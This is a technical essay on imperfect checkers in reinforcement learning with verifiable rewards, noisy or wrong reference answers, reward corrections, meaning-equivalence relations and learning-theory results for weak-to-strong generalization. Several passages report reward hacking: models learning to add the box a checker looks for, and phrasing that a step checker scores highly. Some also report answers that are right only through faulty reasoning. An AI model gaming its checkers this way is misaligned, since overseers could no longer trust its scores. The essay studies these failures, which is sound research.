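This reduction is standard in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a language model writes several responses to each question, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical checker for mathematics. It reads the answer the model put in a marked box, converts fractions to decimals and typesetting code to plain text, and gives a reward of 1 if the result matches the reference and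 0 otherwise.

### Which requirements the reduction meets

Using the checked final answer as the label supplies two of the four definitions that the conditions need for text. The correct set contains every text whose final answer matches the reference, and two texts count as the same answer if their final answers match each other. A correct text and a wrong one never count as the same answer, provided that anything that matches a correct answer also matches the reference.

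Real checkers can break this rule. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. If the reference is 10,000, this checker accepts 10,001 and rejects 10,002. But if we use it to compare two outputs, it treats 10,001 and 10,002 as the same answer, and so joins an accepted output to a rejected one.

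The checked final answer does not supply the neighbourhoods or the carrying rule. Between paraphrases of one question, the carrying rule can leave the final answer unchanged, but someone has to write the rule for neighbours with different answers.

For code and database queries, there is no need to extract part of the text, because running it produces the answer.

| Task | Correct set | Same answer | What can go wrong |
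|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Texts whose final answer matches the reference | The final answers match | The reference gives only one of several valid answers, or the checker misses an equivalent form |
| Code | Programs that pass every test | The programs give the same outputs on all test inputs | A correct and a faulty program agree on every test input |
| Database queries | Queries that return the same rows as a reference query | The queries return the same rows | A wrong query happens to return the right rows, or the reference query is wrong |

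The sameness relation for code is convenient because it needs only the test inputs, not the right outputs. It meets the requirement if a correct program is one that passes these tests, because it then can't join a correct program to a wrong one. But it can fail if a correct program is one that does what the task asks. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a finite set of tests does not establish that a program is correct on every input. Queries have the same weakness. For example, a query that omits the year restriction still returns the right rows from a database that holds only one year.

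Summaries, essays and advice have no short ending that settles whether they are right. A proof question already states the conclusion, so every attempt ends with it and would count as correct. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but Gupta and Joshi note that the check certifies only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

For open-ended tasks, developers often write a rubric and have a language model judge each criterion. This again provides a label, but the rubric may miss what matters. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a model trained with a strong judge met more of the rubric's criteria, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

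### Errors in both directions

A checker can reject a right answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Rule-based checkers that match final answers mostly produce false negatives. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language-model checkers accept a response that is just a colon.

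A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

Tests for code make both kinds of error. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software projects, and a repair counts if it passes the projects' tests. For 28.5% of a sample of these tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that passed but was known to be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). A test can do this if, for example, it requires a function name that the task never mentions.

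A checker's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without a reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. This is a serious problem when comparing a strong student with its weak teacher. If both are wrong on 20% of prompts and the checker accepts all right answers, the teacher's measured error is 13.6% and the student's is 3.4%. The student appears to have corrected most of the teacher's mistakes even though it is no more accurate. Comparing answers with a trusted reference reduces this risk, but only if the reference is right.

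### A dataset of supposedly wrong answers

Two studies from 2025 suggested that accurate checking hardly matters. Lv and colleagues randomly chose 40% of questions and reversed the reward for every response to them. A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under accurate rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. They also trained the model on a dataset in which every reference answer was meant to be wrong, and it still improved considerably.

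Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined that dataset. Its "wrong" references were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang inspected a random sample of 20 and found 8 were right.

They identified two causes. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise the listed answer when it was written in a different form.

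To remove the right answers, Zhu and Kang first asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker then compared each supposedly wrong answer with that list, and GPT-5 re-examined those that still appeared wrong. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of GPT-5's decisions by hand, added the error patterns they found to its instructions and repeated the process. The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The procedure removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems.

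The 16.4% estimate is well below the 8 in 20 (40%) from the first inspection. Even with a sample that small, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%, which excludes 16.4%. The procedure may therefore have missed some right answers, and Zhu and Kang describe their estimate as a minimum.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. Its accuracy was lower than with clean data by 9.0 points on MATH-500, and by 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of problems from American mathematics competitions. Rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box worked at least as well as training on the wrong answers. The average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

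References can also be wrong without deliberate corruption. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries. One author proposed corrections and another verified them, and 372 items (62%) needed correcting. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items than on the corrected ones. Comparing the returned rows is exact, but the result is unreliable when the reference query is wrong.

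### Whether the robustness results survive

Zhu and Kang's re-verification undermines the claim about training on entirely wrong answers, but they go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. It does not explain why random rewards helped, since those rewards never depended on the references. Shao and colleagues attribute that gain to a feature of the training algorithm that amplifies a model's existing behaviors, such as reasoning in code, and they found that Llama and OLMo models often did not benefit. Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

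Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on randomly chosen questions, whereas a wrong reference favours the same wrong answer every time. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors do limited damage because training still moves in the right direction as long as the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. With 40% of rewards reversed, the checker accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so the model learns more slowly. With 50% reversed, the two shares are equal, and training collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments.

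Plesner and colleagues obtained a similar result for code. Each time a question came up, they chose at random whether to reverse the test results for all responses to it. When they reversed the results for up to 20% of questions, the model's average score stayed within a point of its score under accurate tests. However, their intervals include losses of several points, and they evaluated on only 90 problems.

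Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) pose a closer challenge in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They replaced correct references with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so the errors were not random. With up to 30% of references replaced, most models stayed close to their clean results. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science at 70%, while Llama models got worse at 50%. Some of the replacements may have been right, because a frequent answer that a checker rejects may well be a right answer in an unfamiliar form. At low rates the two studies hardly disagree, since a loss of 1.5 points at 10% could also be described as close to the clean result.

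A weak teacher's mistakes resemble wrong references more than chance reversals, since the teacher gives the same wrong pseudolabel whenever it sees the prompt. But all these experiments compare a model trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels, while weak-to-strong generalization compares a student with its teacher. A student can score 1.5 points lower than it would with clean training and still have a much lower error than a teacher that is wrong on 10% of prompts. The wrong references in Zhu and Kang's study also came from the same model they trained, which reproduced them easily and earned 149% more reward on them than on clean data. A student may be less likely to reproduce a different model's mistakes.

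### The effect on the teacher's error rate

False negatives make a teacher look worse than it is. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of a teacher's pseudolabels, but 16.4% of the rejected ones are right, as in Zhu and Kang's dataset. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, the teacher's error rate α is

0.30 × (1 − 0.164) ≈ 0.25.

In Lang and colleagues' bound for covered prompts, the multiplier on non-robust prompts, 2α/(1 − 2α), then falls from 1.5 to about 1. Their expansion value c also changes, because about a sixth of the prompts counted as bad should be counted as good.

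The same error can look like pseudolabel correction. Suppose a student gives exactly the teacher's answers but always writes them in a form the checker recognises. Its measured error is 0.25 and the teacher's is 0.30, so it seems to have improved on the teacher even though it has corrected none of the teacher's answers. This could happen in practice, since Gupta and Joshi report that models in RLVR learn to add the box that a checker looks for. A test of weak-to-strong generalization should therefore re-check a sample of the rejected answers from both models, as well as a sample of the accepted ones.

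### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If we know how often a checker errs, we can correct its verdicts on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the false-positive rate, FP, as the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate, FN, as the chance that it rejects a right one. Their backward correction replaces each reward of 0 or 1 with

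corrected reward = (reward − FP)/(1 − FP − FN).

With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. A wrong answer averages 0. Individual rewards remain noisy, and the noise grows as FP + FN approaches 1.

We can correct α in the same way. If the checker accepts a share A of the teacher's answers, the true share of right answers is (A − FP)/(1 − FP − FN). In the example above, the checker rejected 4.9 of every 74.9 right answers, so FN is about 0.066, and FP is 0. Since A is 0.70, the true share is 0.70/0.934 = 0.75, and α is again 0.25.

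False-positive rates are often hard to estimate, so Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only FN. It multiplies the training update by FN for an accepted answer and by FN − 1 for a rejected one. With the same error rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training mainly pushes the model away from wrong answers. To estimate FN during training, a small language model re-examines a random sample of the rejected answers.

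RLVR usually takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward of all responses to the same question, and divides by the spread of those rewards. This step would cancel either correction, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after it. With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models.

Both formulas assume that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. In practice they also depend on the question. A problem with three valid answers but only one listed reference repeatedly produces false negatives, while a multiple-choice question may produce none. If a question has a wrong reference, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference. The backward correction changes the size of the two rewards but not which is larger, so training on that question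 still favours the wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang tested this case by making half of the references wrong and giving the forward correction the true error rate. The correction did not consistently outperform uncorrected training, and none of the five improved algorithms they tried came within 3 points of training on clean data. On the original database items, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected items.

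Cai and colleagues had tried to anticipate the objection with an experiment that set the false-negative rate at 5% for ordinary answer formats and 45% for unusual ones. The forward correction still raised the average score from 17.6% to 31.9%. The outcomes probably differ because format varies between responses to the same question, so some right answers to each question still earned a reward, whereas no right answer is rewarded when the reference is wrong.

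The theorems use a separate α for each region, so it also matters whether the checker's error rate varies with the question. Suppose the checker rejects 30% of pseudolabels in each of two equally large regions, and all the false negatives fall in one of them. Correcting with the checker's average error rate gives α = 0.25 for both regions, but the true values are 0.20 in the region with the false negatives and 0.30 in the other. Estimating α for each region therefore requires re-checking a sample from every region.

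### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A program that checks only the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders read language-model solutions to 146 olympiad-level problems. Of the 117 solutions with right final answers, only 49.6% had sound reasoning. For one group of problems, all 13 right answers rested on faulty reasoning.

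Stronger models make the same kind of error. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions on which a baseline model's right answers had all come from faulty reasoning. Of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 4 came from faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose the questions for this failure, so these rates do not represent mathematics questions in general.

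The failure also seems to recur on particular questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that 65% of new responses to questions with a confirmed illogical shortcut took a shortcut again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

We can therefore infer little from a guarantee about final answers about the text that leads to them. If the theorems show that a student's final answers are wrong on at most 10% of prompts, and half of its right answers have sound reasoning, as few as 45% of its solutions may be sound throughout. The student's final answers could also improve on the teacher's without its reasoning being any better. If the student copied a faulty argument from the teacher, the sameness relation would not reveal it, because the relation depends only on whether the two numbers match.

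We could instead include a text in the correct set only if its reasoning is sound. But then the final answer no longer works as a sameness relation, because it groups sound and unsound solutions that end in the same number. The teacher may also become too inaccurate for the theorems. For example, if a teacher's final answers are right on 80% of prompts and its reasoning is sound in 49.6% of those cases, α is about 0.60, which is above the limit of 1/2.

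Checking each step would give a label for the reasoning itself. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study checkers that judge whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. They prove that such a checker can turn a writer with only a small chance of producing a correct next step into one that usually produces a correct solution. Training the checker requires either an expert to mark the first faulty step in each attempt or a complete list of each problem's correct solutions, which must be few. The checker tests only whether each step is valid, so it can accept a series of valid steps that never reaches an answer.

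Step checkers in current use are also easy to exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a model to score well on a checker of this kind and then rephrased its responses. This removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a good part of what the model had learned was to use wording that the checker scored highly.

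## Treating different texts as the same answer, or as several correct answers

Most responses contain no final answer that a program can extract and compare. If a teacher writes "Paris" and a student writes "The capital of France is Paris", we need a relation that counts texts with the same meaning as the same answer. For other prompts, such as a request for a proof, two responses with different meanings can both be right, so we also need a theory of which responses belong in the set of correct answers.

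### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two answers as the same if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because short answers are incomplete without it. For example, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own.

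Two texts count as the same answer only if each entails the other. "It arrives at 3 p.m. on platform 4" entails "It arrives at 3 p.m.", but the shorter answer does not entail the longer one, so the two count as different. Separating them is sensible, since the longer answer could have the right time but the wrong platform.

To measure how uncertain a language model is, Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. The entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over more groups. Suppose a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if we count three separate answers, but 0.33 if we put the first two in one group.

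The grouping procedure works as follows:

1. The first answer starts a group.
2. A classifier compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group. The classifier is a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and it runs once in each direction.
3. If both directions give entailment, the answer joins that group.
4. If the answer matches no group, it starts a new one.

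Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because most answers fall into a few groups. On TriviaQA questions, ten answers from a 30-billion-parameter model formed 1.9 groups on average when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it did not.

### Groups that depend on the order

Comparing an answer with only one member of each group is safe if the relation is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A relation that tolerates small differences is not transitive. Suppose three answers to a question about a train are "15:00", "15:04" and "15:08", and the relation matches times up to five minutes apart. "15:04" matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. The groups then depend on which answer comes first:

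| Order of the answers | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| 15:00, 15:04, 15:08 | 15:00 with 15:04; 15:08 alone |
| 15:04, 15:00, 15:08 | All three together |
| 15:08, 15:04, 15:00 | 15:08 with 15:04; 15:00 alone |

If the student wrote "15:04" and the teacher wrote "15:08", they disagree in the first row and agree in the other two. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so their groups can also depend on the order. They inspected the results and found that this rarely mattered.

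We can avoid the problem when counting disagreements, because the bounds only compare two texts at a time. We don't need to group the texts, so the relation does not have to be transitive.

The relation must still never join a correct text to a wrong one, and tolerating small differences makes that harder. Suppose "15:00" is right, "15:08" is wrong, and the relation joins "15:04" to both. Whether "15:04" is right or wrong, one of those links joins a correct text to a wrong one. Any chain of matching texts that begins with a correct text and ends with a wrong one must also contain at least one such link.

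### Agreement with human groupings

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of two datasets to check whether the classifier recognised answers with the same meaning. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, where the questions are about a given passage. They also checked 100 of its decisions on CoQA answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random. Many of these answers were nonsensical, and the classifier was right only 61% of the time.

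Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the classifier's missed matches from its false matches. Missed matches only loosen the bound on the student's error, but false matches can make it invalid, so we can't tell from a 7.3% error rate alone whether the bound still holds.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) provide part of the missing information in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They assembled 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person grouped the responses by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person on whether two responses belong in the same group, averaged over questions. The embedding methods group responses whose embeddings are close together.

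| Method | Questions where the person found several meanings | Questions where the person found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, trained classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two-way entailment, general language model | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, automatic radius | 0.69 | 0.60 |

In the last column, the person put all responses in one group, so a method can only make mistakes by separating texts that belong together. The trained classifier did this for 11% of pairs and the general language model for 20%. In the middle column, a method can also wrongly join texts. Widening the radius from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered agreement there from 0.82 to 0.66, probably because it joined responses with different meanings.

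These figures come from one annotator and from groups of responses by a single model. But a test of weak-to-strong generalization compares texts by two models, which may have quite different writing styles.

The definition of the correct set also affects whether the theorems apply. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.3. For TriviaQA, this rule agreed with human judgement on 96% of the 200 answers they checked. The 30-billion-parameter model's error rate was 0.494 under this rule, 0.544 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.606 with exact matching. If this model were the teacher and all the questions formed one region, its error rate α would be below the theorems' limit of 1/2 only under the first rule.

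### Factual equivalence

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the standard tools measure the wrong thing and that a comparison should establish whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. They call this factual equivalence. They tested the tools on four kinds of answer pairs, with 1,000 of each.

| Tool | Pairs | Should they match? | Average score |
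|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
| A language model's internal representations | Contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" | No | 0.87 |
| Entailment classifiers | Two correct answers of very different lengths | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment classifiers | A full correct sentence and the bare name | Yes | 0.27 |

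The embedding scores are more worrying for our purpose than the low entailment scores. They suggest matches between right and wrong answers, while the low entailment scores suggest missed matches, which only loosen the bound. A cut-off of 0.95 would still separate the average pair, which scores 0.91, but the range of cut-offs that would do so is narrow. One of the radii that McCabe and colleagues tried, 0.1, corresponds to a similarity of 0.9, although they chose their own embedding model.

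Scores of 0.27 and 0.29 look much worse than Kuhn and colleagues' accuracy of 92.7%, partly because they are averages rather than shares of correct decisions. The pairs also differ. Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose answers of unequal length, while Kuhn and colleagues compared one model's answers to the same question, which tend to look alike. A weak teacher that writes single words and a strong student that writes full sentences would produce pairs more like those of Hoche and colleagues. We therefore need to measure a sameness relation's mistakes on actual pairs of student and teacher texts.

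Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model that reads the question together with each answer. Each training example has three answers to one question, two correct and one wrong, as judged by a language model. Training raises the similarity between the two correct answers until it is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity between a correct and a wrong answer. They then added the embedding model to existing methods that use a set of a language model's sampled answers to predict whether it is wrong. This improved the predictions in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the best existing method.

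This training comes close to what a sameness relation requires, because it separates correct answers from wrong ones. However, it treats all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning. For the question about Beethoven, "Fidelio" and "Für Elise" would form a matching pair, which doesn't harm the bound because both answers are right. But the model could learn to match any two titles, and then it would also match "Fidelio" with Mozart's "Don Giovanni".

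Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary embeddings. They replaced the entailment classifier with clusters of embeddings and found that the uncertainty scores predicted wrong answers about as well as before. They chose the clustering thresholds separately for each model and dataset to get the best predictions.

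Good predictions of this kind do not show that the groups match meanings. Unless all the embeddings are practically identical, the procedure always divides them into at least two groups, so it splits even ten paraphrases of the same answer. This may have little effect on which questions look most uncertain, but using the groups to define which answers are the same would add false disagreements to the count.

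### Different answers that are both right

Even a perfect measure of meaning would not determine which answers are correct. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational, for example, can differ in meaning and both be correct. One starts from a fraction p/q in lowest terms and shows that p and q must both be even, which is a contradiction. Another counts the factors of 2 on each side of p² = 2q² and finds an even number on the left and an odd number on the right. Conversely, two models can make the same faulty argument in different words. McCabe and colleagues also warn that answers with many different meanings need not be wrong, and that a model can be confidently wrong.

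If we compare proofs by meaning, a student and teacher count as disagreeing when they each give a different one of these two proofs, which loosens the bound. A student that gives one proof for a prompt and the other for its paraphrase also counts as inconsistent, although both proofs are correct. Treating all correct proofs as the same answer would avoid both problems, but would again require a correctness check. For such tasks we need to know the set of correct answers, and what a learner can find out about that set depends on the feedback it gets.

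### A simple rule for what is correct

Earlier theory of learning from demonstrations usually assumes that the demonstrator belongs to a known, limited class. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to such a class, and they allow any demonstrator.

When prompts have several correct answers, one rule can be compatible with many demonstrators. With 10 prompts and 3 correct answers to each, one rule is compatible with (2³ − 1)¹⁰, or about 282 million, demonstrators, even if we count only those that choose evenly among some or all of the correct answers to each prompt. Conversely, for each demonstrator that is always right, we can define one rule that accepts exactly the answers it might give. When demonstrations are correct, a result for limited classes of rules therefore also covers limited classes of demonstrators.

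The assumption matters for training. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises likelihood, meaning it makes the training answers as probable as possible. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail even when every demonstration is correct. In their simplest case, the possible answers are 0 and 1, and one candidate rule accepts only 0 for every prompt while the other accepts both answers. If the first rule is true, every demonstration is 0, which fits both rules. A model that always gives 0 on the training prompts and 1 on all others has the highest possible likelihood, yet it is wrong on every new prompt.

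Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail even when models are not free to behave differently on new prompts and must choose evenly among all the answers that one candidate rule accepts. For example, suppose a single prompt has 20 possible answers. Rule A accepts answers 1 to 10, while rule B, the true rule, accepts answer 1 and answers 11 to 20. The demonstrator always gives answer 1. An even choice under rule A gives that answer a probability of 1/10, compared with 1/11 under rule B. Maximum likelihood therefore selects rule A however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting model is right only 10% of the time.

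These examples show that high likelihood alone does not guarantee that fine-tuning succeeds, but not that fine-tuning usually fails, since real language models have other tendencies that influence what they write for new prompts.

Joshi and colleagues' own method is a weighted vote. Each candidate rule starts with a weight of 1. For each prompt, the learner gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rules that accept it. It then sees a correct demonstration, but nobody tells it whether its own answer was right. It updates the weights as follows:

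- A rule that rejects the demonstration drops to zero.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles its weight.
- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

The total weight never increases. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstration, so the rules that accepted only the learner's answer weighed at least as much as the rules that accepted only the demonstration. The first group's weights drop to zero and the second group's double. The true rule's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total, so with 1,024 candidate rules the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the remaining rules can need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of rules.

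In the case with answers 0 and 1, 0 always wins the vote because both rules accept it. The method avoids the failure of maximum likelihood by preferring answers that are right under many of the remaining rules.

### One tested answer against any number of demonstrations

Hanneke and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback. The learner may see every correct answer to each training prompt, propose an answer and find out whether it is correct, or see one correct demonstration. The kind of feedback matters a lot in their three-label example from earlier, where label 1 is always correct under the ordinary rules but never under the one exceptional rule, which accepts labels 2 and 3.

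| Feedback | What one example reveals | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full correct set | Whether 1 is in the set | One |
| One tested answer | Whether 1 is correct, if the learner tests it | One |
| A demonstration | Only 2 or 3, if the demonstrator never gives 1 | No number is enough |

To see why demonstrations fail, suppose that the exceptional rule is true with probability 1/3. Otherwise one of the ordinary rules is true, with a coin flip for each prompt deciding whether 2 or 3 is correct alongside 1. The demonstrator shows the answer chosen by the coin flip in either case, so the demonstrations contain no clue about which kind of rule is true. For a prompt that was not in the training data:

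- Answer 1 is wrong if the exceptional rule is true, which has probability 1/3.
- Answer 2 is wrong if an ordinary rule is true and the coin chose 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
- Answer 3 is wrong with probability 1/3 for the same reason.

Every choice is therefore wrong a third of the time. If n prompts are equally likely and the learner has seen m demonstrations, its expected error is at least

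(1/3) × (1 − 1/n)ᵐ.

With a million prompts and 1,000 demonstrations, this is still about 0.333. For any number of demonstrations, a large enough set of prompts keeps the error close to a third.

Hanneke and colleagues derive a general criterion from this kind of failure. When a demonstration is correct under several rules, the learner cannot tell from it which rule is the true one, so it needs an answer that works for all of them. Let ℓ be the largest number of correct answers any prompt can have, and let the intersection of several rules accept only the answers that all of them accept. They prove that a class of rules is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of all intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules is learnable from full sets.

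The number ℓ + 1 arises because, if a collection of correct sets has no answer common to all of them, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of those sets also have no common answer. To find them, it is enough to take any one set, which has at most ℓ answers, and add, for each of its answers, another set that lacks it. In the example, intersecting the exceptional rule with an ordinary one leaves a single correct answer for each prompt, 2 or 3, in an arbitrary pattern that nobody can learn from a sample.

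Even where demonstrations are enough, many may be needed. In the worst case, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 2^ℓ, whereas with full sets the number of examples only about doubles.

### No limit on the number of correct answers

These results depend on ℓ, and free text has no natural limit on the number of correct answers. Learning theory usually characterises learnability with a dimension, a number that is finite exactly when a class is learnable. The usual dimensions have finite witnesses, meaning that the dimension of a class is the largest value, or the limit of the values, among its finite subclasses. Hanneke and colleagues prove that when every set of correct answers is finite but the sets have no common size limit, no dimension with finite witnesses characterises learnability, whether the learner sees full sets or demonstrations.

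The proof divides the prompts into infinitely many blocks. Block 1 has 3 possible answers, block 2 has 4, and so on. Each block has a class of rules that exclude one answer per prompt in that block and accept every available answer elsewhere. The excluded answer is 1 except on finitely many prompts, which can be anywhere in the block. None of these classes is learnable, because the learner can never rule out exceptions among unseen prompts.

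Combining a finite number of rules from each class gives a learnable class. In late blocks, random guessing is good enough. In block 98, for example, a random guess among 100 answers is wrong only 1% of the time. In early blocks, finitely many rules have only finitely many exceptions to learn.

If a dimension with finite witnesses characterised learnability, it would be infinite for each of the unlearnable classes. We could then choose the finite selections so that their dimensions grow without limit. The combined class would have infinite dimension even though it is learnable, which is a contradiction.

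The theorem shows that no single number of this kind can be used to test which classes are learnable. This doesn't make free text unlearnable. For example, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for finitely many candidate rules still holds.

Limiting the length of outputs would make ℓ finite, but when the output is a proof, ℓ would still be so large that a penalty of 2^ℓ would be meaningless. A sameness relation can help by letting us count meanings rather than texts. The correct answers to "Name a continent" then shrink from countless phrasings to seven. For this use, the relation does have to be transitive, because it must divide texts into fixed groups.

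### Demonstrations from a weak teacher

The results on correct sets mostly assume correct demonstrations, which a weak teacher does not supply. Hanneke and colleagues also consider a setting in which no candidate rule has to fit all the data, but each demonstration must still be correct for its prompt. The basic form of Joshi and colleagues' vote is especially vulnerable because one wrong pseudolabel reduces the true rule's weight to zero, and no later example can restore it.

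Joshi and colleagues do have a version for imperfect demonstrators, which changes the weights more gently. If every prompt has a correct answer and answers are simply right or wrong, it guarantees that

learner's mistakes ≤ (1 + 2γ) × demonstrator's mistakes + log₂(number of rules)/γ,

where γ controls the size of the changes. Take 1,000 prompts, a demonstrator that is wrong on 200 of them, 1,024 candidate rules and γ = 0.2. The learner then makes at most 1.4 × 200 + 10/0.2 = 330 mistakes. With more prompts and a smaller γ, the bound gets closer to the demonstrator's error rate, but it never falls below it, so any improvement on the teacher still has to come from expansion.

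Correct-set theory does help us decide what to check. In the three-label example, testing one answer was more informative than any number of correct demonstrations. Checking a few well-chosen answers, including ones the teacher never gives, may reveal more about the correct set than collecting more pseudolabels.

### Graded correctness

Some outputs are better described by how accurate they are than as right or wrong. For example, a ranking of ten items with one neighbouring pair swapped is nearly correct. For such outputs we can replace the sameness relation with a distance, such as the number of pairs that two rankings order differently.

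The argument for pseudolabel correction carries over if the carrying rule preserves distances. Suppose the student's ranking for one prompt differs from the true ranking by 2 pairs, and its ranking for a neighbouring prompt differs by 3 pairs from the one the carrying rule produces from the first. By the triangle inequality, the student's second ranking is at most 5 pairs from the truth. If the teacher's ranking for that prompt is 12 pairs from the truth, the student has improved on the teacher, and their rankings differ by at least 7 pairs. This calculation includes the small differences that a tolerant sameness relation would ignore.

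There is already a theory of learning from inaccurate labels of this kind. Weak supervision combines the labels from several cheap, unreliable sources. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended it from fixed lists of labels to any labels with a distance between them, including rankings. The combined label is the one with the smallest total distance to the sources' labels, where more accurate sources get more weight.

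The surprising part is that we can estimate each source's accuracy without true labels. Suppose the labels are numbers, and each of three sources gives the true number plus an independent error that averages zero. The average squared difference between two sources is then the sum of their average squared errors. If D₁₂ is this difference for sources 1 and 2, and so on, then

average squared error of source 1 = (D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃)/2.

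If the three differences are D₁₂ = 5, D₁₃ = 10 and D₂₃ = 13, the sources have average squared errors of 1, 4 and 9. An average that weights each source by the inverse of that error has an average squared error of about 0.73, which is lower than the best source's error of 1.

Vishwakarma and Sala (2022) prove much more general results in *Lifting Weak Supervision to Structured Prediction*. They show how to estimate the sources' noise almost exactly, given enough data, when the labels come from a finite set with distances defined between them. A flexible model trained on the resulting pseudolabels has nearly the same guarantee as one trained on clean labels.

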